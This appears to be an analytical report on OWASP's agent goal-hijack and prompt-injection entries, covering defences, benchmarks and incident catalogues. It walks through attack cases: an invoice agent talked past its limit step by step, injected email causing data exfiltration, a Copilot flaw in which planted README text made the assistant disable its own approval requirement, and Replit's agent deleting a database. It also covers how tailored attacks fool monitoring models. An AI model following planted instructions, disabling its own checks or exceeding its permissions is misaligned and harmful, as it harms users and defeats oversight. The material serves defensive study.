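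Her hesitation is still understandable, because most people think of prompt injection as a command that the attacker slips in, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Howe instead gave the agent a reason to approve the invoice, one that appealed to something its operator really wanted. A human clerk under pressure to clear a backlog might have approved the invoice after reading the same message, and nobody would call that an injection.

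T6 describes the attack better, although Howe didn't give the agent a new goal. She got it to put speed ahead of the limit, and the operator had set both. "Goal manipulation" fits only if it includes changing the priority of existing goals. But the label does draw attention to a design mistake, because the operator gave the agent two aims that could conflict and apparently no effective rule about which should take priority. A developer who filed the case under LLM01 would probably add a filter for hostile prompts and might leave the conflict in place.

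T6 describes the problem in this case better, but the older entries, LLM01 and Excessive Agency, offer the most reliable fix. A few lines of ordinary code could reject any invoice above $20,000 before the model makes a decision, however urgent the sender claims it is. Howe recommends such validators, along with replacing autonomous agents with fixed workflows where possible. LLM01:2025 already includes checking output with code, and taking the decision away from the model addresses the excessive autonomy covered by Excessive Agency.

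The attack is also hard to classify under OWASP's distinction between single responses and many steps. Howe needed several messages to prepare it, but the harm came from one decision to approve one invoice. A strict reader could say that she manipulated the agent's goals but altered only a single response.

The many-step problem appeared in the next part of the demonstration. Howe submitted an invoice $1,500 over the limit, and the agent refused it. When she reminded the agent of the invoice it had just approved and said the new one was just as urgent, it approved that too. She calls this memory poisoning, but the reminder was true, and the agent was treating its own earlier mistake as a precedent.

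After moving from $21,000 to $21,500, Howe remarks that "we could just do this forever". If each further invoice were $500 larger than the last approved one, 39 more approvals would bring the amount to $41,000, over twice the original $20,000 limit. No invoice would be more than about 2.4% larger than the one before it. As with drift, a reviewer would see the problem only by comparing each approval with the original limit.

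A demonstration of one deliberately weak agent can't show how often such attacks succeed. But Howe's method resembles one that Meiri (2026) describes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published on the site of Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications. Meiri writes that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, its tools and the limits of its protections before they exploit it. Howe's questions about the approval criteria did this on a small scale, and she suggests guardrails that look for such questions and for users who keep pressing after a refusal.

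### GrafanaGhost under both entries

Howe had doubts about LLM01, but OWASP has since filed an attack called GrafanaGhost under both LLM01 and ASI01. The attack appears in OWASP's exploit round-up for the first quarter of 2026, which OWASP says covers 1 January to 11 April. Grafana is software that companies use to display data from their systems on dashboards. According to Claw Times, a site that summarised the round-up, the attack used indirect prompt injection against Grafana's AI integration to create a way to take data out.

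Claw Times reports that the round-up matches each of its eight incidents to both OWASP lists. If so, GrafanaGhost was filed twice because of the format, and its agentic label isn't evidence that LLM01 was insufficient or that OWASP's analysts saw the injection and the redirected agent as two separate things to record.

One of the other incidents suggests how loose the matching can be. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 gigabytes of data. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits. Neither OWASP list is a natural place for this case, because both describe risks to applications that contain AI, and here the attackers used AI to break into other systems.

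Adding the ASI01 label to an LLM01 entry is informative only if some LLM01 injections don't qualify for it. An injection that lets an attacker extract data qualifies for LLM01 on that fact alone. To add ASI01, an analyst should also show that the planted text changed the task or the plan, for example by making the assistant run a query its user hadn't asked for. Without that requirement, any injection that leaks data would count as a goal hijack. This is also the problem with using EchoLeak as the named case for ASI01. OWASP could make the second label informative by recording some injections under LLM01 alone, such as those that only spoil one answer.

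### What OWASP changed in August 2026

According to Real Python, only prompt injection, in first place, and sensitive information disclosure, in second, keep their positions in OWASP's new edition of the LLM list. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, which ReversingLabs notes pushed supply chain risks down to fourth and data and model poisoning to fifth. Improper output handling, in which applications pass a model's output to other software without checking it, is now last.

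Meiri writes that Excessive Agency and Hidden Context Exposure have become more prominent as models move from generating text to carrying out multistep workflows. The ranking supports this only for Excessive Agency. Hidden Context Exposure may be a wider category than System Prompt Leakage, which it evidently replaces, but voters ranked it eighth, down from seventh.

OWASP also changed its ranking method. Invicti (2026), a company that sells security testing, reports that OWASP analysed a collection of real incidents for the first time, though the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote. Invicti quotes OWASP as saying that the vote and the data "parted ways in specific, useful places".

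Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept its first-place ranking although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Attackers may seldom use it, or victims may record the stolen data without discovering the planted text that caused the theft. The second explanation is plausible for agents, since the harmful action is usually easier to find than its cause. The incident counts don't show which explanation is right, so the ranking appears to rest mainly on expert judgement.

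Excessive Agency has firmer support. In the press release for the new edition, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, who says Excessive Agency is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. He concludes that companies should start by containing what a "fooled agent" can reach before it acts. Bargury also reviewed the agentic top ten, so he has no obvious reason to favour the LLM list. His advice strengthens the case that the Excessive Agency entry covers much of what companies need for hijacked agents.

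The project's leaders give similar advice for the list as a whole. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes them telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in OWASP's press release that developers need enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do". Including decisions brings the LLM list close to ASI01, which covers decision pathways.

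According to Cyber Security News, an OWASP appendix also maps every risk in the LLM list to the agentic top ten and to outside catalogues, including those of NIST and the US research organisation MITRE. A security team that finds an injection can therefore look up the related agentic risks. The mapping helps people who have to report in several formats, but an analyst can't tell from a link between two entries when only one of them applies.

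LLM01:2026 narrows the gap with ASI01. Invicti reports that OWASP widened the entry to cover attacks that combine text with other media, attacks that persist in memory beyond a single response, and the "agentic blast radius", meaning how far the damage can spread through the systems an agent can reach. LLM01:2025 gave agent developers the least help on persistence and blast radius.

HackerDNA paraphrases the new definition as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. If the paraphrase is accurate, OWASP still defines prompt injection by behaviour and leaves goals and plans to ASI01. The definition would also depend on the developer's intentions, whereas OWASP never settled whose intentions count for goal hijack. The invoice agent would then be an easier case, because its developer clearly did not intend it to approve $21,000, whatever the person submitting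 the invoice wanted.

LLM01:2026 now covers instructions that stay in an agent's memory and can influence responses for weeks, so the contrast with a "single model response" no longer holds for this edition. If OWASP revises ASI01, it will need to base the distinction on the agent's task instead of the number of responses affected.

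## Do the controls that goal hijack calls for work?

Some of these controls work well in tests, though agents finish moderately fewer tasks with them in place. The best results come from having a second model compare an agent's actions with its user's task, and from locking the agent's plan before it reads anything an outsider wrote. But many of these tests used attacks not tailored to the defence, and several of OWASP's newer recommendations, such as signed goals, appear to have no published tests.

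### What OWASP recommends

Velida's *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* quotes most of ASI01's recommendations and applies them to an agent he built to answer questions about his own fitness data. T6's measures are in OWASP's threat document. The table shows which of them already had a counterpart in OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications.

| Recommendation | Where OWASP makes it | Counterpart in the 2025 LLM list |
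|---|---|---|
| Treat all natural-language input as untrusted | ASI01 | Filtering and marking of untrusted content (LLM01) |
| Clean data from emails, files, tools and other agents | ASI01 | Filtering (LLM01) |
| Give tools the least privilege, and have a person approve high-impact actions | ASI01 | The same two measures (LLM01) |
| Attack the agent regularly and check that it can recover | ASI01 | Adversarial testing (LLM01), without the recovery check |
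| Lock the system prompt and control changes to it | ASI01 | A system prompt that fixes the model's role (LLM01), without change control |
| Check intent before high-impact or goal-changing actions | ASI01, T6 | None |
| Keep a signed record of the authorised task | ASI01 | None |
| Monitor for departures from the goal | ASI01, T6 | None |
| Have a second model flag goal deviations | T6 | None |
| Give the agent no more autonomy than it needs (least agency) | The agentic top ten as a whole | Excessive Agency (LLM06) |

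ASI01 also advises companies to include agents in their insider threat programmes, which look for employees who misuse their access. This helps against an employee who types hostile prompts, but much less against hostile instructions in an email from a stranger.

The inherited controls still have their old weaknesses. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack* (2026) lists text patterns for an input filter, one of which matches "first", "also" or "additionally" followed by "send", "forward" or "copy". This pattern would catch a planted request to "also send a copy to this address", but it would also flag a caterer's message saying "please also send the final guest numbers" and miss "a copy should go to this address". Adversa AI acknowledges that varied natural language makes such patterns less reliable.

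OWASP's measures for T6 are mostly aims. It recommends "goal consistency validation", "planning validation frameworks" and "boundary management for reflection processes", but doesn't explain how to build any of them or how large a deviation should trigger an alarm. ASI01 is more specific, with instructions on when to check intent, who or what may give approval, and what to do when the agent departs from its task.

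### Locked goals and signed records

ASI01 recommends that developers write the agent's priorities and permitted actions into the system prompt, lock it, and require human approval for any change. Velida keeps his prompt in a configuration service that only administrators can edit. The application loads it once at startup, and the service logs every change.

This control protects against someone who gets into the configuration and quietly rewrites the system prompt, but not against prompt injection, which leaves the system prompt unchanged and adds a competing instruction to the context.

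T6 has a similar gap. OWASP recommends counting how often an agent asks to change its goals, since repeated requests could mean someone is manipulating it. That works only if the agent has a stored goal and a formal way to request a change. The email assistant has neither, so the count stays at zero throughout the attack.

OWASP addresses the missing goal field with the "intent capsule", which it calls an emerging pattern. The application writes down the goal, its constraints and its context at the start, signs the record, and attaches it to each cycle of the agent's work. The signature is a code computed from the record and a secret key. If anyone alters the record, the code no longer matches, and the application can refuse to continue.

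Adversa AI publishes a short program that illustrates the idea. Its capsule holds the user's goal, the user's identity, the time, the allowed tools, an autonomy limit from 1 to 5, and a list of words that mean an action needs approval. Before an action runs, the program checks whether the tool is allowed and whether the action's description contains any of those words.

The program never compares the action with the goal. If the email tool is on the list and "send" is not among the words that need approval, the program lets the stolen thread go out. The record includes the autonomy limit, but no check uses it. The signature doesn't cover the list of words that need approval, so an attacker who could edit the capsule could empty that list without invalidating the signature. Adversa AI offers the program only as a sketch, and a developer could fix these faults quickly. But the missing comparison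 is a problem for any capsule, because a signature can prove only that nobody has altered the record of the task. Deciding whether an action serves the task requires a separate check.

The record still helps because it gives that check something reliable to compare against. If the application instead asked the hijacked agent what its task was, the agent might give the attacker's version.

The agent also must not be able to change the record or the settings that enforce it. Adversa AI describes a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, published in August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773. An attacker planted instructions in a project's README file, and the assistant followed them and edited its own settings to turn off the requirement for user approval. It could then run any command the attacker wanted.

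### An intent check, step by step

Sotiropoulos's email attack is a convenient example for explaining an intent check, because the agent shifts from summarising a thread to sending the thread and its attachments outside the organisation. If the agent has general permission to send email, its access rights alone would not stop this.

1. The application records the authorised task before the agent opens any mail. It copies the user's words, "summarise this thread", and lists the actions the task plainly needs, which are searching the mailbox, reading messages and opening attachments.
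2. The agent reads the thread, including the planted message, and proposes an action. It asks to run the email tool, with an outside address as the recipient and the earlier attachments included. The application holds the request.
3. The application compares the request with the record. Ordinary code finds that sending email is not on the list. A second model then gets the user's words and the proposed call, and judges whether sending these files to this address would help to summarise the thread.
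4. The answer is no, so the application blocks the call and logs it. It could also pause and ask the user. Either way, the agent can go on to write the summary.

This follows ASI01's advice to pause or block on an unexpected shift, show the deviation to someone and record it. OWASP allows the confirmation to come from a person, a policy engine (software that applies fixed rules) or the platform's own guardrails.

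When an application asks a person to approve a high-impact action, LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* recommends showing a plain-language risk summary instead of an explanation generated by the model. The user should see the recipient's address and the names of the files. A hijacked agent's explanation might repeat the attacker's claim that office procedure requires a copy.

People also tire of approving actions. OWASP treats this as a separate threat, "Overwhelming Human-in-the-Loop" (T10), and recommends automating low-risk approvals and limiting notifications. This makes the automatic comparison more important, because it determines which actions a person sees.

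### When the task is vague or changes

The example works because "summarise this thread" is a narrow request. Suppose the user had written "sort out the catering for Friday". That task could include sending emails, sharing a guest list and paying a deposit. If a planted message says the caterer needs every guest's phone number to confirm the booking, the second model has no good reason to block the agent from sending them, because doing so fits the task as the user stated it. The agent would then be sending private data to an attacker.

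A developer could ask users to be more precise, but people use agents partly to avoid spelling out every step. The check is therefore weakest for the open-ended tasks where an agent saves the most work.

Legitimate changes cause a different problem. The email assistant was right to open the caterer's revised menu, but the only reason to open it was in the caterer's email. A second model that sees only the user's request and the proposed action can't know about the menu, so it blocks a useful change. If the developer also shows it the emails, it can judge such changes, but it then reads the attacker's text too, which may fool it.

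In the example, the application avoids this by putting "opening attachments" on the list from the start. That works for steps the developer foresaw, but it would not help if an email contained a good reason for an unforeseen step, such as checking a price on the caterer's website.

The application also has to update its record when the user changes the request. Otherwise, if the user adds "and send the summary to Dana", it will block an email the user wants. These updates are safe if the application accepts them only from the user's own chat box. If the agent itself can update the record, an attacker who persuades it to do so with a planted message can make their own task the authorised one.

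OWASP recommends that two agents verify any change an agent makes to its own operational goals. How much protection the second agent adds depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack fools each agent 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, it fools both 1% of the time. If both run on the same model and read the same email, they may well fail on the same attacks, and the figure could be close to 10%.

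A cautious check also interrupts legitimate work. If it wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions and a task takes 20 actions, about 33% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.98^20) would be blocked at least once, and would then stop or need a person's attention. This is a good reason to follow OWASP's wording and check only high-impact or goal-changing actions. If only two of the 20 actions needed a check, the share would fall to about 4%.

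Some attacks, such as agent data injection and Howe's urgent invoice, pass even a perfect comparison because the agent is still doing its assigned job.

### Tests of task-alignment checks

Jia, Wu and colleagues tested an early version of the intent check in *The Task Shield* (2024). Their system uses a model to judge whether each instruction in a message or tool result, and each tool call the agent proposes, contributes to what the user asked for. If an instruction or call doesn't, the system tells the agent instead of simply blocking it, so the agent can try again without it and return to its task.

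Task Shield was tested in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI also used, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. The attacks succeeded about 2% of the time with Task Shield, compared with nearly half the time without it. With the defence running, the agent completed about 70% of its users' tasks. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that checking against the user's task can stop most ready-made attacks without making the agent useless.

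A few months later, Meta published a similar tool, *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa et al., 2025), which is a set of open-source protections for agents. One part, AlignmentCheck, uses a second model to check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's request for signs that the agent is now pursuing something else. OWASP recommends a similar control under T6, in which a second model audits the agent and flags significant deviations from its goal.

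On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%. The share of users' tasks the agent completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%, or by about a tenth. When Meta combined AlignmentCheck with PromptGuard, a small model that scans text for signs of injection, the attack success rate fell to about 1.8% and the agent completed 42.7% of tasks.

The two teams protected different agents, whose success rates without any defence were already far apart, so these figures don't show that Task Shield reduces task success less than AlignmentCheck does. In both cases, a comparison with the user's task stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks.

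Unlike a check on single actions, AlignmentCheck's second model reads the agent's whole history, so it could in principle notice gradual drift. OWASP most needs a monitor for this kind of drift, but AgentDojo doesn't test for it, and whether AlignmentCheck catches it is an open question.

Both tools also need a second model to review what the agent is doing at every step. Meta's version relies on a large one. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day would notice the cost and delay, and may be tempted to check only some actions or use a smaller, less reliable model.

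### Detecting drift inside the model

A hijack may be detectable before the model writes anything. *Get My Drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, a detector that uses the model's activations, which are lists of numbers the model computes to represent what it has read so far. The researchers recorded the activations after the model had read the user's instruction and again after it had read an outside document, then trained a simple classifier on the difference.

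The difference should reflect new information if the document contained only information, but look like the start of another task if the document contained an instruction that the model was taking up. Given one random case with a planted instruction and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. It also worked on types of attack that were not in its training data.

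This approach is appealing because an attacker who disguises an instruction still needs the model to follow it, and following it may leave a trace. But the experiment tested models reading a single document, with no tools and no sequence of actions. It measured detection but not how much useful work an agent would lose if the detector stopped it.

That loss could be large even with a very accurate detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and an agent reads 10,000 documents, ten of them hostile. The detector would catch about ten attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. About ten in every eleven alarms would be false, and a person reviewing them would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

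Few companies could use this method, because it requires access to the model's activations, and a business that rents a model over the internet receives only the text it produces. The model's provider could run such a detector, as could anyone running an open model on their own machines. Since the detector looks for new instructions, it would probably miss a document that contains only a false fact, such as a wrong account number.

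### Fixing the plan before reading anything

The methods above look for signs that an agent has gone wrong. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system designed to prevent planted text from changing the agent's plan.

CaMeL splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out. For the email assistant, the program would search for the caterer's thread, pass the messages to the second model to find the unanswered questions, and show the user the result. The second model reads the messages but has no tools and can only return an answer to the program. If a message contains an instruction to send a copy of the thread, the assistant doesn't send it, because the program has no step that sends email and the second model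 can't add one.

Some tasks require sending email. If the user asks the assistant to email the summary to the venue's manager, whose address is somewhere in the thread, the program takes that address from text that an outsider may have written, so an attacker could plant a false one. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a rule, such as requiring the user to confirm any address taken from an outsider's message.

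On AgentDojo, the researchers report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks while guaranteeing that its security rules were followed. An agent without the defence solved 84%, so CaMeL solved about one-twelfth fewer tasks. Adversa AI also cites the 77% figure. Attacks on the protected agent almost never succeeded. An early version of the paper reported that the system used nearly three times as much text as an ordinary agent, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

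The guarantee has limits. Adversa AI writes that untrusted data "can NEVER affect program flow", which is too strong. A program may contain a condition, such as booking the cheaper of two caterers, that depends on prices in documents outsiders wrote. A false price then sends the program down the wrong branch, although every step was in the plan. Debenedetti and colleagues also exclude attacks that only corrupt text. A planted message could still make a summary misleading, because the second model reads the message and writes the summary.

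Fixing the plan early also makes agents less useful. A program written beforehand would find the caterer's revised menu only if it included a step for opening attachments, and it could not include every step that a message might justify. Tasks such as "do what the client asks in this email" are harder still, because the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the untrusted text.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole plan, with branches for what the agent might find, before it sees any screen that could contain an attack. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones, a far larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. An agent that works through a screen has to react to what it sees at nearly every step, so it can plan far less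 of its work in advance.

They also found that an attacker can get around the design by altering what appears on the screen, so that the agent takes a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation. They call this branch steering. The plan is safe from outside instructions, but as with the false price, the agent still has to trust what it sees to choose between branches.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

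*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks tailored to each one, and the attacks defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. The paper concludes that a defence should be judged only by how it performs against attackers who know about it and adapt.

This affects how far the other results can be trusted. The 2% for Task Shield and the 2.9% for AlignmentCheck come from AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, which were written to hijack an agent, not to fool a second model that checks it. In CAISI's tests, attacks written for one model did far better than the standard ones, which suggests that these figures could rise considerably under tailored attacks. An attacker who knows that a second model compares each action with the user's task would write a message that makes the harmful action look necessary for the task. A request to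 "send the thread to the archive so that the summary can link to it" already does this to some extent.

CaMeL is in a better position because its protection against new steps doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. The first model never reads the attacker's message, so the wording can't influence that model. The attacker would have to look for a gap in the security rules, a fault in the interpreter, or a decision in the program that depends on outside data.

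In tests by Choi and colleagues, agents with leading defences resisted nearly all planted instructions, but falsified data fooled them far more often. A company should therefore be cautious about a product whose maker reports test results only for planted instructions.

### Least agency

Limiting what a hijacked agent can do makes sense if a determined attacker can get past most checks. OWASP's principle for this is least agency. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Adversa AI's version also includes disabling unneeded tools and restricting the agent's data to what the task requires.

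Least agency is wider than the older principle of least privilege, which concerns access. An agent may have permission to send email but very little agency, if it can only prepare drafts and the user has to press send. Another agent with the same permission might decide for itself when to write, to whom and how often, so an attacker who hijacks it can do much more.

A useful way to apply the principle is to check which capabilities an agent combines. Adversa AI warns of a "lethal trifecta", an agent that can reach private data, reads content from outsiders and can send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data. The email assistant needs the mailbox and has to read strangers' messages, so the practical choice is to stop it from sending data out. Removing the email tool isn't enough to do this, because in EchoLeak the data left through the address of an image.

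Velida applies the principle to his fitness agent by giving it only tools that read data, so a hijacked agent could not change or delete his records. He also limits each request to 50 records to keep an attacker from extracting large amounts at once. But the agent can request further pages, so the limit does not restrict the total it reads during a task. A cap on the total number of records per task would close this gap.

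Velida's tools also reject badly formed input. A date field accepts only a date, so a hijacked agent that sends a database command instead gets an error. This is good practice, but a hijacked agent can still pass the check by sending a valid date. Velida also points out that even a read-only agent could give him misleading health advice, which no restriction on its tools would prevent.

OWASP also recommends just-in-time access, in which the application grants the agent a tool only when it is needed and withdraws it straight afterwards. This shortens the time in which an attacker could use the tool, but it works only if something other than the agent decides when the tool is needed. An agent following a planted instruction to send an email will request the email tool just as it would for a legitimate task.

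No experiment measures least agency as a general principle, and it is hard to see how one could, since the principle means something different for every agent. Parts of it need little testing. If an application has no code for sending email, no prompt can make it send one. It is less certain whether the developer has found every other way data can leave the application, and how much useful work the restrictions prevent the agent from doing.

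### Which recommendations nobody has tested

LatticeFlow links OWASP's recommendations to tests that a company can run on agents built with Anthropic's managed service. Most of the tests for ASI01 check how the agent is set up. The test for locked prompts checks whether the system prompt states the agent's goals and permitted actions. One test for untrusted input checks whether the prompt tells the agent to treat such input with suspicion. The test for intent validation checks whether approval gates exist for the actions the operator has marked as high-risk.

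An agent could pass all of these checks and still be easy to hijack. An approval gate covers only the actions someone has marked for approval, and having one doesn't show that anyone compares the action with the task. LatticeFlow also checks for safeguards on tool outputs, but this check always fails because the managed service doesn't support adding them, so it can't distinguish well-protected agents from poorly protected ones.

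One of LatticeFlow's tests for ASI01 does attack the agent. An automated adversary tries to move the agent outside its intended use over several turns of conversation, and a second model then decides whether the agent was hijacked. This is much closer to what a buyer would want to know, though it covers a hostile user in conversation and not a message planted in an inbox. LatticeFlow lists no test for behavioural baselines or goal-drift monitoring.

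Several of OWASP's recommendations also appear to have no published experiment that compares attack success with and without them:

- locking the system prompt and controlling its versions
- binding the task to each cycle in a signed intent capsule
- counting an agent's requests to change its goals
- tracking an identifier for the active goal and raising an alarm when it changes
- having two agents verify a change of goal

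The lack of a test is more worrying for goal-drift alarms than for prompt locking. Locking a prompt is ordinary access control, and its effect on someone who tries to edit the prompt is well understood. The claim that it also helps against injected text does need evidence, and there is little reason to expect it to be true. But a company might rely on goal-drift alarms to notice attacks that its other controls have missed. Velida's own agent normally uses one to three tools per turn, and he suggests a simple alarm that goes off when it makes ten or more calls. The email attack needs only one extra call, so it would not set off this alarm.

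The intent capsule would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, let attackers study how it works, and report both the attack success rate and the share of tasks completed. They would also need to test a version that keeps the record but leaves out the signature. If that version did as well as the signed one, the benefit would come from comparing actions with the task, and the signature would matter only where an attacker could edit the record.

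## How has the goal hijack entry been received?

OWASP's agentic top ten drew warm praise when it came out, much of it from people who had helped to make it. OWASP reports that several large companies use its work on agents, but those reports concern documents that predate the Agent Goal Hijack entry (ASI01). Researchers have begun to use the entry to label incidents and to check their own tools for gaps. There appears to be little independent evidence that it helps prevent attacks.

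### Who praised the list

OWASP printed nineteen endorsements beneath its launch press release. At least ten came from people who had worked on the list: five from the review board, three from the core team and two from others who say they contributed. One of the board members, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, called the guidance "timely, technically sound, and immediately actionable". His opinion is worth more than most because he is a specialist and NIST doesn't sell security products, but he was judging a text he had helped to review.

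Some companies advertised their own products when they endorsed the list. HUMAN mentioned its product for governing agents, and Lasso Security praised the list and mentioned its "runtime-intent security solutions" in the same sentence.

Only two of the nineteen endorsements mention goal hijacking by name. Most are praise for the list's timing, community or general usefulness, with little about ASI01. Rock Lambros, a core team member who helped write the list, comes closest to judging the idea behind the entry. He gives OWASP's own argument for the list, that LLM security "focused on single model interactions", whereas agentic security deals with models that can "plan, persist, and delegate".

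Sotiropoulos and colleagues also quote an unnamed national cybersecurity agency, which called the text "another phenomenal document" while thanking OWASP for the chance to review it, so this too was feedback from the consultation.

### What other organisations have adopted

In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues list several signs that industry has taken up OWASP's work on agents.

| Organisation | What it did, according to OWASP | OWASP document concerned |
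|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Referred to it in its work on how agents fail | The threat document (*Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*) |
| NVIDIA | Referred to it heavily in a safety and security framework for agents | The threat modelling guide |
| GoDaddy | Implemented it and put it into production | A proposal for an Agentic Naming Service |
| Amazon Web Services and Microsoft | Referred to it or embedded it in products | The threat document |

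None of these examples concerns ASI01, or could have, because the post announced the release of the top ten. The threat document contains the older entry on goal manipulation (T6), but a company can cite a list of seventeen threats without using that one. OWASP's phrase for what Amazon and Microsoft did, "reference or embed", could mean anything from a footnote to a working control. GoDaddy's case is the most concrete because it involves software that is running. That software is a naming service, which helps agents find and identify one another. This is useful against forged messages (ASI07) but does little to stop an instruction planted in an email.

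The AI governance framework of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists six of the ten entries in OWASP's agentic list, including Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01). It leaves out tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. A bank that uses the framework will therefore come across ASI01 but not ASI02, the entry that overlaps with it most. The listing makes ASI01 easier to find and refer to, but it doesn't show that any bank has changed a control because of it.

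Official bodies are linked to the list mostly through individuals. NIST hosts the January 2026 slides by Sotiropoulos. He has also influenced official guidance by writing the implementation guide for the British government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity, which he says is now part of a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Financial Conduct Authority took part in the consultation. These links don't show that any of these bodies has adopted ASI01 or committed to using the list.

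OWASP's *Resources Library* describes a crosswalk that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four OWASP lists to controls in established security and compliance frameworks. A company that already has to follow one of those frameworks can use the crosswalk to look up which existing controls relate to goal hijack. But OWASP drew up the links, so they are not evidence that the bodies behind those frameworks accept the entry.

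### What OWASP reported after six months

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, was the project's first broad review of the field after the top ten. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the previous year's edition listed plausible threats, while the new one links nearly every category of agentic risk to published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breach reports. Zenity's *Inside the OWASP State of Agentic Security & Governance*, a notice for a webinar with the report's authors, says that most of these risks "were still hypothetical" in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the top ten's launch post of December 2025, which said the risks were not theoretical.

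The finding most relevant to goal hijack (ASI01) is that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten agentic categories. This supports the idea that hostile text can start many kinds of attack, but it doesn't show how many incidents belong under goal hijack or whether goal hijack deserves first place.

Most of the incidents that Help Net Security describes fall outside the goal hijack entry. In March 2026, attackers stole a publishing token for LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models, and released two versions with a backdoor. Users downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In another case, the makers of a malicious email connector published fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that sent data out. Both are supply chain attacks (ASI04), and neither depended on a model wrongly treating text as an instruction.

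Two flaws in coding agents come closer to prompt injection. In Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the agent's working environment so that commands the user had already approved ran the attacker's code. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's own output could redefine the limits of its sandbox. Planted text might be the first step in exploiting either flaw, but both are failures of containment. Help Net Security's other main example, Replit, involved no attacker. The article therefore gives better evidence for limiting what agents can do than for its headline about prompt injection.

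OWASP also counted security advisories for agent projects, and the workflow platform n8n (57) and Claude Code (22) had the most. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, the number of advisories seems to rise with a project's popularity and community activity as well as its autonomy. More people look for faults in a widely used tool, so many advisories may mean that its maintainers are diligent.

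The review's main argument is that AI safety and AI security can no longer be separate jobs once an agent acts on live systems. Replit's agent deleted a database without anyone attacking it, but an attacker could have used the same permissions to cause the deletion through prompt injection. ASI01 applies only when there is an attacker, but that distinction doesn't affect whether a coding agent should be able to delete a production database.

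Many companies can't yet apply ASI01's more advanced advice. They can't compare an agent's actions with its task if they don't know the agent is running, and according to IBM data from the review, cited by Help Net Security, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting "shadow AI", the tools employees use without approval. OWASP's new maturity model starts with finding such tools and adds real-time monitoring and ways to stop an agent quickly only at its third level.

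### How researchers have used ASI01

The largest attempt to apply the ten entries is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public incidents. It contains 487 records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated flaws, 451 of which fall within the scope of OWASP's list. To classify a record under ASI01, the registry required its source to show that content from an attacker redirected "the agent's objective, decisions, or action path".

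This rule is close to OWASP's definition and just as broad. The researchers assigned 964 codes to the 451 records, and 350 records (78%) had more than one, so OWASP's categories overlap for most of the recorded cases. The overlap does no harm when the codes serve as an index for testers looking up past cases of a certain kind, which is how Kumar and colleagues treat them. They warn against using the counts to rank risks, so the catalogue can't confirm or refute ASI01's first place.

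Kumar and colleagues record EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot, as demonstrated, with no documented harm to a customer. They give Copilot the lowest of their four levels of autonomy because it "did not own an ongoing task". That rating is another reason to doubt that EchoLeak was the best example for an entry about redirected tasks.

The catalogue also includes many harmful incidents that fall outside ASI01. In 336 records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and in 81 of those someone was actually harmed. By the paper's counts, 34 of the 81 (42%) had no attacker, so they could not be goal hijacks. The share might be very different across all deployed agents, because the records include only what people chose to publish, and the largest block came from a single research website. But a company that prepares only for hijacked agents would be unprepared for much of the recorded harm.

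A second human reviewer checked the catalogue's labels but could see the original labels while doing so, so the check doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree on ASI01. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells agent security products.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, took the opposite approach and put each attack in only one class. They reviewed 98 sources, identified 284 distinct attacks and sorted them by the mechanism each one needs to work. One of their eight classes covers prompt injection and action hijacking. Another covers the manipulation of goals, tasks and planning, which they reserve for attacks on how an agent selects goals or divides up its work.

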